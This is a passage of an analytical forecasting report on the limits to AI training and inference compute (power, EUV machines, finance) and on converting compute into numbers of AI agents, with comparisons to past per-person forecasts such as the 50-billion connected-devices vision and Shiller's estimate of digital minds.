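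The share of the world's chips that one training run can use also limits the 1,000-fold projection. Epoch AI says that a leading run uses about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it is under way, so for some years training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips. It expects that stock to grow 2.3x a year, or 64-fold in five years. A run 1,000 times larger would then need about 39% of the world's capacity. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that one company could put between 16% and 40% into a single run. The projection is near the top of that range, unless companies make their training runs longer or use their chips more efficiently.

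### Why the lowest limit is below every median

A training run has to fit within all the limits, so the lowest one sets its maximum size. When the limits are uncertain, the median for the lowest limit is below the median for any individual limit.

As an invented example, suppose AI compute has four independent limits, each with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.7, so that each limit's 90% interval runs from about 32 to 316. Any one limit has an 84% chance of being above 50. The chance that all four are above 50 is 0.84 to the fourth power, or about one in two. The median of the lowest limit is therefore about 50.

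A forecaster who calculated each limit's median separately and took the lowest would get 100, twice the right answer. The chance that all four limits are above 100 is one in sixteen.

The effect is smaller with fewer limits. With two such limits, the median is 68. A limit whose median is ten times higher than the rest hardly changes the result. Epoch AI's latency limit, for example, is far enough above the others to have little effect.

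The effect is also smaller when the limits are correlated, as they tend to be when they share a cause such as investment. In its 2024 model, Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data-centre power and growth in chip production, reasoning that investors who pay for one will also pay for the other. The next table applies different correlations to the four invented limits.

| Correlation between each pair of limits | Median of the lowest limit | Level that the lowest limit has a 5% chance of exceeding |
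|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 73 | 215 |
| 1 | 100 | 316 |

Increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.5 raises the median by about a fifth and the 5% level by half, so correlation matters more for a safety margin than for a central forecast. A grid planner who treated the limits as independent would prepare for a high case of 105, but with a correlation of 0.5 the high case would be 160.

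Shortages can also partly offset each other. Epoch AI assumed that if chips improved slowly, companies would run them for longer, with a correlation of −0.7 between chip efficiency growth and training time. An analysis that held training time fixed would overstate how restrictive a shortage of good chips is.

### Which limits are hardest

The firmest limits come from physics, but they are too high to matter in this period. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, more than 200 million times as much. The real gap is smaller, because one operation erases many bits. But Epoch AI expects chips to become only about four times as efficient by 2030, which would still leave them far from Landauer's limit.

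Equipment is a hard limit only until suppliers have had time to build more of it.

| What has to be built | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | Less than a year | Patel |
| Gas or solar power plant | Less than two years | Epoch AI |
| Electrical transformer | Up to two years for delivery | Epoch AI |
| Chip factory | Two to three years | Patel |
| Connection of a new US power plant to the grid | Five years on average | Epoch AI |
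| Transmission line | About ten years | Epoch AI |

A chip factory started at the end of 2026 can't produce anything before the end of 2028, but a data centre started at the end of 2028 could open during 2029. The number of chip factories is therefore close to fixed for a 2028 forecast, while only transmission lines and some grid connections are close to fixed for a 2031 forecast.

These lead times help explain why Patel and Epoch AI name different bottlenecks. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit because it assumed supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. Patel thinks companies can solve power shortages relatively quickly, and he expects EUV machines to be the main limit by 2028 or 2029.

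Epoch AI's own cost figures partly support Patel. Building enough new gas plants to run a company's chips would add only about 20% to the cost of the chips in 2024, and about 40% by 2030. Companies can also avoid the queue for a grid connection by putting the plant next to the data centre. But Epoch AI doubted that costs would stay this low for expansions much beyond 100 GW, and local shortages could still delay individual projects. Patel's ordering seems more likely for the world as a whole, because chipmakers have few ways around a shortage of EUV machines.

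One alternative is to make AI chips in older factories that don't use EUV. Patel's interviewer suggested that this might add 50 to 100 GW. Nvidia's A100, made on a 7-nanometre process, performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as its much newer B100. Patel replied that this comparison understates the gap, since large models run on many chips at once and newer systems pass data between them much faster. In some inference tests, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, although they perform only two or three times as many operations per second. He thought companies might still use the old factories if they were desperate enough for compute. The lithography bound therefore applies to advanced chips, and a determined buyer could exceed it by spending a lot of money and using a lot of electricity.

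Financial limits are lower than the lithography bound but much easier to change. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs about $50 billion. At that price, building 200 GW a year would cost $10 trillion, a sixth of the $60 trillion that Epoch AI estimates the world's workers earn each year. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, enough for about 20 GW. By comparison, the EUV machines already in factories could make enough chips for 70 to 85 GW a year if used only for AI. Europe 2031 forecasts about 340 GW of added capacity by 2031, which would cost about $17 trillion, or an average of $2.8 trillion a year.

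Investors could decide to spend that much. Epoch AI argues that spending trillions would make sense if AI could replace a large part of human labour. Maarten Voncken, a research director at ASML, similarly says in IO+'s *The limits of innovation* (2026) that the chip industry is for now limited mainly by what is economically worthwhile, not by what is technically possible. But investors can lose confidence within months, leaving companies with chips and buildings they can't use profitably.

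Political limits can change just as quickly. Two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs. Governments can block or speed up projects like this.

The limits a planner should use depend on the error they want to avoid. A grid planner worried about a shortage should leave finance and politics out of the upper bound, because either constraint could loosen before the power lines are ready. A company worried about having too many chips should focus mainly on financial and political limits.

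### Whether supply responds to price

A bound based on equipment could be too low, because high prices lead suppliers to make more. The 3.5 EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the finished data centre, so chipmakers could afford to pay ASML far more. Patel expected a slow response because ASML relies on more than ten thousand suppliers, some with very few specialists, and many of them didn't believe that demand would grow so much. He thought that even an aggressive expansion would bring production to only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030.

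ASML is now expanding faster than that and could pass Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. In *ASML Holding NV*, a transcript of a call with investors, chief executive Christophe Fouquet says the company expects to ship about 65 EUV machines in 2026, over 50% more than in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) announced plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30% in 2027, and said it was considering another 30% for 2028. That would mean 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*.

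Much of the increase comes from using existing buildings better. ASML is shortening its tests and using former research clean-room space for production, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. It has also begun to charge more because its machines are scarce, or is at least considering it. A summary in Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) says managers stressed "value-based pricing" and flexibility while demand is high.

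By July, customers had already booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. In October, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), Fouquet said that supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 even with the planned expansion, and that ASML was looking for ways to expand further. ASML had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

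The effect on the bound is fairly small, because most of the machines that will be working in 2028 are already in factories or on order. The table below starts with 275 machines at the end of 2025, the middle of Patel's range. His figures for 2028 and 2029 are interpolated, and the last column assumes ASML keeps growing 30% a year.

| | Patel's estimate | ASML's plan, then no growth | Growth of 30% a year to 2030 |
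|---|---|---|---|
| Machines made in 2026 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Machines made in 2027 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Machines made in 2028 | 87 | 110 | 110 |
| Machines made in 2029 | 93 | 110 | 143 |
| Machines made in 2030 | 100 | 110 | 186 |
| Total at end of 2028 | 512 | 535 | 535 |
| Total at end of 2030 | 705 | 755 | 864 |
| Possible AI chip output (GW a year, end of 2030) | 201 | 216 | 247 |

ASML's plans raise the total number of machines in 2028 by only about 4%. If production keeps growing by 30% a year, the 2030 total is 23% higher than Patel's, but the machines make less than 10% more chips in total between 2026 and 2030, because most of the extra machines arrive near the end of that period. Higher prices therefore increase supply, but slowly enough that the lithography bound remains useful for about five years.

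Upgrading existing machines could raise the bound sooner than adding new ones. ASML sells upgrades for machines already in factories. Strong demand for these upgrades was the main reason its service revenue beat its third-quarter forecast by about €400 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If upgrades made 700 machines 10% faster, they would add as much capacity as 70 new machines, which is more than ASML expects to ship in all of 2026.

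## Turning compute into a number of AI agents

Factories and power plants limit how many chips there can be, but companies planning services and engineers planning networks usually want to know how many AI agents those chips could run. An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing the errors. Estimates of the compute one agent needs differ far more than estimates of how many chips exist, so the conversion accounts for most of the uncertainty in a forecast of agents.

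### The formula and Epoch AI's estimate

The usual method divides the compute available for running models by the compute needed to do one person's work:

*digital workers = (C × u) / (F × T)*

*C* is the number of operations the chips set aside for inference could perform in a day at full speed, and *u* is their utilisation. *F* is the number of operations the model needs to generate one token, and *T* is the number of tokens it needs to match a day of human work. A digital worker is therefore an amount of output equal to one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. An agent instance, by contrast, is one running copy of the AI. To count instances, a forecaster replaces *T* with the number of tokens one copy generates in a day.

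In October 2025, Epoch AI used this method to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. It estimated from press reports that the company had 1.1 million H100e and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. At the H100's 8-bit speed, those chips could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Chips that serve users spend much of their time waiting, so Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30%. It used a figure of 10^25 FLOP a day, which corresponds to a utilisation of 12%.

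Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so generating a token takes 10^11 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP. On those figures, OpenAI could generate 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at its recent growth rate it would have reached about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for companies that connect their own software to the model, this comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

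Epoch AI took some reassurance from the fact that Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. But in its later work on the compute crunch, Epoch AI wrote that Google's totals very likely include users' input. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, as that work assumes, Google's models would have generated only about 3.5 trillion tokens a day. The comparison therefore gives little support to the 19 trillion figure.

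The next step is to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI started with the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that is 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would match eight hours of thinking by about 80 million people.

Epoch AI's first method treats a GPT-5 token as worth as much as a token of human thought. Its second method uses tests by METR, a research organisation that measures how long people take to do the tasks it gives AI systems. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour working day therefore needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

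Epoch AI combined the two methods and published a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day.

Token use at some companies is of a similar size. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts into about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. These employees work alongside the AI, so the figures are better evidence of how many tokens an employee can use than of how many it would take to replace one.

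Tokens per worker-day is the most uncertain of the inputs:

| Input | Epoch AI's range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100e | 1.75 |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| FLOP per token | 10^11 to 6 × 10^11 | 6 |
| Tokens per worker-day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

Combining these errors on a logarithmic scale would give a range of about 80-fold if they were independent, and about 2,000-fold if they all reached their extremes together. The published interval covers a factor of 750, which is closer to the second figure. A wide interval seems right because the value of a token depends so much on the task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use in thought, but it can need many more for a hard programming problem.

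The estimate is also a year old. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. Another year at that rate would raise the median from 7 million to 28 million, if OpenAI still used the same share of its chips for inference and its models still needed as much compute for a day's work. Forecasters can at least replace the 44% share with a newer figure, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how the largest developers divide their compute between research, training and inference.

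### Why brain-based estimates are so much lower

An older method doesn't use tokens. It divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain, usually taken to be 10^15 FLOP/s. That figure comes from a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, in which Joe Carlsmith judged that this much compute was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

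OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day averages 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough to match about 116,000 human brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only 70 times smaller.

The next table gives the compute per worker-day under each method. The token-based rows use 5.3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is 10^25 divided by 19 trillion.

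| Basis for one worker-day | FLOP per worker-day | Workers from 10^25 FLOP a day |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought, 240,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10^17 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, 800,000 tokens | 4.2 × 10^17 | 24 million |
| Epoch AI's median, 2.7 million tokens | 1.4 × 10^18 | 7 million |
| METR tasks, 8 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 2.4 million |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for 8 hours | 2.9 × 10^19 | 350,000 |
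| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for 24 hours | 8.6 × 10^19 | 116,000 |

All six rows start from the same chips, so the gap comes entirely from how much compute a worker-day takes. Working hours account for a factor of three, because the brain-based method runs each brain around the clock, while a token-based worker does an eight-hour day. After correction for this difference, the brain-based count is about one-twentieth of Epoch AI's median.

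That factor of 20 is the main disagreement. Eight hours of brain-level compute would be enough for about 54 million GPT-5 tokens, but GPT-5 needed at most 8 million to do a day's work on METR's tasks. For tasks that today's models can do, the token-based figure is better evidence because people have observed models doing them. However, METR's tasks were all in software, and a system that could do every job might need much more compute for each one.

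The brain figure is uncertain. If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough, the count rises to 3.5 million eight-hour workers, half of Epoch AI's median. A planner can treat the count based on 10^15 FLOP/s as a low case, but it isn't a lower bound, since some work might take more than that.

### When memory is the limit

The formula measures chips by their operations per second and accounts for every other limit through utilisation. That can mislead, because chips that run AI agents often spend more time moving data than calculating.

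To generate a token, a chip has to move the model's weights from memory into its processors. It also has to move the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far. The model can process a user's whole input at once, so the chip can read the weights once for thousands of tokens. But the model generates output one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each one.

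Epoch AI worked through this for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If a single user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the rack spends about 870 milliseconds reading data and 1.5 milliseconds calculating, so its processors are idle more than 99% of the time.

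Operators avoid this waste by serving many users in a batch, since one reading of the weights serves all of them. In theory, reading the weights limits speed until the batch reaches about 870 users, after which calculation is the limit. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that, in practice, chips reached about 65% of their rated calculating speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed.

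Input length matters even more. Each user has a separate KV cache, and agents tend to have large ones because they keep long records of code, documents and earlier steps. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate with Kimi K2.6. The last column divides its results by 35 tokens a second, which it considers the slowest speed users will accept.

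| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Agent instances at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Longer inputs reduce the number of instances by a factor of 40, even with the same chips and model. They require more calculation as well as more memory traffic, so bandwidth explains only part of the drop. A forecast of the number of agents that omits input length could be wrong by more than a factor of ten for this reason alone.

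For this reason, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

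In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used this index to estimate the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1). A forecast starting from 7 million digital workers would reach 32 million after a year at that rate, but only 18 million at the 2.6-fold rate for 8-bit operations.

The higher rate probably won't last. According to the iXBT article, most of the gain came from a single hardware change, from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300, which served eight times as many agent requests per chip. Epoch AI's model predicts a gain of only about 2.2 times for the next generation, Vera Rubin. The index also assumes ideal software. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 produced about half of the predicted output.

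Direct tests can give very different ratios between chips than Epoch AI's index does. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded coding sessions to find how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting targets for speed and delay. Nvidia says the requests average about 27,000 tokens and that the test includes pauses, typically of about a second, while agents wait for other software. In Nvidia's results, reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 supports 57.5 agents and an H200 supports 1.4. The difference is 41-fold, compared with eightfold in Epoch AI's index. The speed targets are a likely reason, since a slower chip may meet them only by serving very few agents at once.

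### Earlier forecasts of AI copies

Several well-known forecasts estimate how many AI copies could run, but they differ in the compute, dates and speeds they assume. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of compute as the training took to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

He gave no date, but his claim can be tested against a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Running 300 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s for a year would take about 9 × 10^30 FLOP, nearly 50 times as much. At the compute per worker-day implied by Epoch AI's median for GPT-5, 300 million digital workers would need 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP for the year, slightly less than the training run.

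But a model trained with that much compute might cost far more to run than GPT-5. If it followed the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, it would have about 41 trillion parameters, and each token it generated would cost about 150 times as much as one from GPT-5.

| Assumed cost of a worker | Workers for one year from 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Same as GPT-5 in 2025 | 380 million |
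| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, running continuously | 6 million |
| 41-trillion-parameter model, 2.7 million tokens a day | 2.5 million |

The closest row depends on what developers do with the extra compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in training compute makes the model ten times larger, so the same increase in inference compute supports only ten times as many copies. If developers keep their models small and train them on more data, the number of copies can grow as fast as the compute. GPT-5's estimated size suggests that they have tended to keep models small, which favours the first row. A larger model might need fewer tokens for each task, which would raise the figure in the last row. All three figures are somewhat too high, because chips usually run at lower utilisation when serving users than when training.

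Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, made a more concrete estimate for GPT-4. He assumed a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which requires hardware that delivers about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, the same hardware could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second.

AI 2027 has the best-known figure. In the summary of his compute forecast, Dean expects the leading company to use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words (about 670 tokens) a second. His detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second for the last quarter of that year, so the total output in the summary is about 2.6 times that in the table.

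Multiplying the number of copies by their speed makes these estimates comparable. The last column again uses 2.7 million tokens per worker-day, and the number of copies for OpenAI is based on an assumed 35 tokens a second.

| Estimate | Hardware | Copies | Tokens per second each | Tokens a day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | GPT-4's training cluster | 300,000 | 10 | 0.26 trillion | 0.1 million |
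| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 (480,000 H100e) | 6 million | 35 | 19 trillion | 7 million |
| Dean's table | 6% of the leading company's chips, late 2027 (1 million H100e) | 600,000 | 430 | 22 trillion | 8 million |
| Dean's summary | As above | 1 million | 670 | 58 trillion | 21 million |

In Dean's table, the superintelligent workforce of late 2027 generates only slightly more tokens than OpenAI's models did in 2025. It runs on about twice as many chips, but he assumes a model with 2 trillion parameters, so each token takes more compute. The effects in AI 2027 therefore depend much more on how much better each token is than on the number of copies. Converting these copies into digital workers at GPT-5's rate would leave out most of the effect the scenario attributes to them.

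A company can also trade the number of copies against the speed of each copy. Dean considers 1,000 specialised inference chips that he expects in 2027, running a 10-trillion-parameter model. They could serve 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output by a factor of 15. A company might still choose it for research in which each step depends on the one before.

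Dean based his figures on memory bandwidth, and those for early 2027 look too high once processing speed is also considered. He projects 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second, with 10 trillion parameters each, which takes 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The 400,000 H100e he assigns to the task could deliver at most 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, even with 4-bit numbers, so they would have to run at 86% utilisation. At 30%, the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, they could support only about a third of the copies he projects. His figures for the end of 2027 need about 26% utilisation, which is more plausible. An estimate has to account for both bandwidth and processing speed, because whichever runs out first sets the limit.

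### What counts as an agent

Two people who know everything about the hardware could still give different numbers of agents if they count different things. The next table uses an invented company whose agents generate 35 tokens a second whenever they run.

| Count | What it includes | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | Every agent with its own credential or directory entry, whether or not it is running | 10,000 |
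| Sessions | Every conversation or task that agents worked on during the day | 5,000 |
| Agent instances, peak | Copies running at the busiest moment | 600 |
| Agent instances, average | Copies running at a typical moment | 200 |
| Digital workers | The day's output divided by 2.7 million tokens | 220 |

The company could truthfully report any number of agents from 200 to 10,000. Assuming 240,000 tokens per worker-day would raise its count of digital workers from 220 to about 2,500. Someone buying chips needs the peak number of instances, while someone designing an address system needs the number of identities, which can grow even if the amount of hardware is fixed.

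Sessions are especially hard to count because one can contain others. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a test of coding agents in which one main conversation can start several others. An observer could count these as one agent or several. A session can also stay open for hours while the agent waits for a person to reply, taking up memory but doing no computation.

The word "instance" has a second meaning, and confusing the two can cause large errors. Dean uses it for one set of weights loaded onto hardware, and multiplies instances by batch size to get the number of copies. In his example with 1,000 chips, each instance serves 440 copies.

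Actual counts of running agents are rare. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published one in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes this platform as the most-used internal one, so the company's total could be higher. The count also excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers.

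The company also said that it had screened more than a billion agent decisions that month. That is about one decision every 80 seconds for each of 30,000 agents running continuously, which suggests that most of them were working rather than sitting open. If each generated 35 tokens a second without a break, they would produce about 90 billion tokens a day, equal to the output of 34,000 digital workers at Epoch AI's median rate. Pauses for tests and other software would lower that figure.

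At the rates in Nvidia's tests, running 30,000 agents would take about 520 GB300 chips or 21,000 H200s. Claude may need more compute than the open model used in those tests, but even 21,000 H200s is small next to the 480,000 H100e that OpenAI was using for inference in 2025. Anthropic could probably have run many more agents if it had had useful work for them and a way to check the results. Dividing total compute by the compute each agent needs therefore gives the number that could run, but companies may choose to run far fewer.

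The number of agents can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. Some of that growth may come from longer tasks or more expensive models rather than more agents. But if the number of agents at Anthropic doubled as often, it would grow from 30,000 to almost a million in five months, long before a new data centre could open.

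## Projecting agents, robots and devices from population

Many well-known forecasts start from demand instead of compute, and estimate how many agents, robots or connected devices each person will have. They use some version of this formula:

*units = population × share who adopt × units per adopter*

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 40% of them use AI agents, and each user has three. The country then has 60 million agents. For business software, the population might be employees or companies instead of adults.

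Forecasters usually know the population to within a few per cent. They know much less about the share who will adopt, but that share can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 40% can be too low by a factor of 2.5 at most. The number of units per adopter has no such ceiling, so it is the main reason a forecast may be too low.

Error in the population figure adds very little to the error in the result. Suppose the typical error, also invented, is 2% for population, a factor of 2 for the share and a factor of 5 for units per adopter. If these errors are independent, the typical error in the result is a factor of about 5.8, and it would still be about 5.8 if the forecaster knew the population exactly.

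### How well forecasters know the population

Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares the UN projections made since 1968 with the latest population estimates. Most were wrong by 1% to 2%, and none by more than 5%. In 1968, for example, the UN projected 4.46 billion people for 1980, and the latest estimate for that year is 4.44 billion.

Some older projections also did well. According to the National Academies' *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, the UN's 1958 projection of 6.28 billion people in 2000 was 3.6% too high, and its 1968 projection for that year was 7% too high. The 7% error exceeds the maximum error of 5% that Our World in Data found, partly because the National Academies used an older estimate of the population in 2000.

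Population changes slowly because most people alive today will still be alive in thirty years. Errors in the forecasts for individual countries also partly cancel when the UN adds those forecasts up, but this doesn't help a company that sells in only one country. The National Academies found that the average error for a country was below 5% after five years but 17% after thirty, and a few errors exceeded 50%.

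The largest errors by age were for young children and the elderly. In 15-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN overestimated the number of children under five by 12% and underestimated the number of people over 80 by 12%. For people aged roughly 15 to 64, the errors for major world regions were no more than 2%, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the number of AI chips already sold. Most workers are in that age group, so population should add little error to a regional forecast of workplace agents.

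### Fifty billion connected devices

The best-documented failure of the per-person method is a forecast about the "Internet of Things", the network of meters, cars, appliances and other objects that exchange data. In an interview with Mehta (2010), in *Ericsson CEO*, Hans Vestberg, the new head of the Swedish company Ericsson, described a "vision" of 50 billion connected devices by 2020, with radios in pacemakers, cash registers and electricity meters. Ericsson stood to gain from these connections because it sells wireless network equipment and manages networks for other companies.

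Dave Evans of Cisco, which also sells network equipment, published the same figure a year later. In 2012, IBM predicted a trillion connected devices by 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016). Cisco later put the number for 2015 at 16.3 billion, so IBM's forecast was about 60 times too high. Even if all 7.8 billion people alive in 2020 had adopted connected devices, each would have needed about 128 of them to reach a trillion.

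Around 2015, Ericsson cut its own forecast for 2020 to 26 billion. Total Telecom reported that the company still said this confirmed it was "well on the way" to the vision of 50 billion. By 2016, Evans had lowered his figure to 30 billion, and the research firm IHS Markit expected 30.7 billion.

The best available count for 2020 also comes from Ericsson. In January of that year, its strategic marketing manager, Stephen Carson, put the total at nearly 23 billion, made up of 8.7 billion subscriptions, 1.7 billion machines on cellular networks and 12.5 billion non-cellular connections (Rogerson, 2020, *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?*).

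| Figure for 2020 | Devices (billion) | Devices per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson's vision, 2010 | 50 | 6.4 |
| IHS Markit, 2016 | 30.7 | 3.9 |
| Evans, 2016 | 30 | 3.8 |
| Cisco's later forecast | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Ericsson's revised forecast | 26 | 3.3 |
| Ericsson's count, January 2020 | 22.9 | 2.9 |

The original figure was 2.2 times Ericsson's count. The forecasts made four or five years ahead were between 14% and 34% too high. The difference is slightly smaller if "by 2020" means the end of the year. Cisco's forecast implied growth of about 10% a year, and at that rate Ericsson's total would have reached about 25 billion by December.

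Carson told Rogerson that the 50 billion had been a vision, not a prediction. He said Ericsson had assumed that nearly everyone would have around ten connected devices, which was true in many rich countries but not in Africa and other poorer regions. Ten devices for everyone would have come to 78 billion, so the vision is closer to applying the rich-country ratio to 64% of the world's people.

That mistake could be an error in either the share who adopt or the units per adopter, because the 22.9 billion devices equal ten each for 29% of the population or 2.9 each for everyone. A forecaster therefore has to define an adopter before estimating either factor. Units per adopter will be much lower if an adopter is anyone with a mobile phone than if an adopter is someone with a house full of connected appliances.

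### Slow adoption and different definitions

The often-cited figure of 9 billion connected devices worldwide in 2020 comes from Eseye, a company that sells connections for such devices. That figure would make the forecast more than five times too high, but Carson objected that it covered only subscriptions.

| What the count includes | January 2020 (billion) | 50 billion divided by the count |
|---|---|---|
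| Subscriptions only | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| Plus machines on cellular networks | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| Plus non-cellular connections | 22.9 | 2.2 |

The choice of definition changes the device count by a factor of 2.6, more than the 2.2 by which Ericsson's old figure exceeds even the broadest count. The broad definition seems fairer, because Carson described the original vision as covering devices connected through home routers as well as phones. He had a reason to prefer it, however, since a larger count makes Ericsson's figure look better. Even with that definition, slow adoption accounts for an error of about a factor of two.

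Research firms disagreed just as much about how many devices were already connected. In 2016, Gartner put the number at 6.4 billion, leaving out smartphones, tablets and computers, while IHS Markit included them and got 17.6 billion. IEEE Spectrum explains that firms typically add up sales, subtract devices that owners have replaced or thrown away, and then estimate how many of the rest ever go online. IHS Markit assumed that people switch on 90% of communications devices but connect perhaps only half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars.

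Including phones also made some forecasts look more accurate than they were. In 2016 the research firm IDC forecast 28.1 billion devices by 2020, excluding smartphones, tablets and computers. Ericsson's count without subscriptions is 14.2 billion, which may include some computers. IDC's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about two, only four years ahead. Forecasters already understood the phone market, so most of the uncertainty was in the newer devices.

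### Shiller's estimate of digital minds

The per-person method is even harder to apply to products that barely exist. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2025) tries to forecast how many AI systems people might come to regard as having minds. He has no product to sell, since he works at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and a grant from the Navigation Fund paid for the report.

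Shiller defines a digital mind by five observable traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these traits to qualify, but not all. He leaves open whether any such system would be conscious. He counts minds from the user's point of view, so if one model running on one group of chips provides virtual friends for a hundred people, he counts a hundred minds.

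His first method covers 17 possible uses, from virtual friends and assistants to robot nannies and military drones. For each use, he estimates when a suitable product will appear, how many people might want one, how quickly adoption will spread, at what level it will stop, and how many each buyer will own. He also estimates the fraction of products that would have enough of the five traits. The model draws a random value for each input and repeats this many times to produce a range of outcomes.

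Robot pets are his worked example. He gives them an even chance of reaching the market, most likely between 2028 and 2032. If they do, 5% to 25% of the world's pet owners are potential customers, and 10% to 30% of those eventually buy one. Four out of five buyers own one robot pet and the rest own two, for an average of 1.2.

The middle of these ranges gives about 36 million robot pets for every billion pet owners, and the ends give 6 million and 90 million. Here units per adopter is the most certain factor after population, because few people want many pets. Timing is much less certain. If 1% of potential customers buy in the first year and the number of robot pet owners grows 70% a year, adoption reaches 20% in less than six years. At 10% a year, which is also within Shiller's range, it takes more than thirty years.

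He adds the results for all the uses together:

| Year | Sum of medians | Sum of means | Sum of 97.5th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
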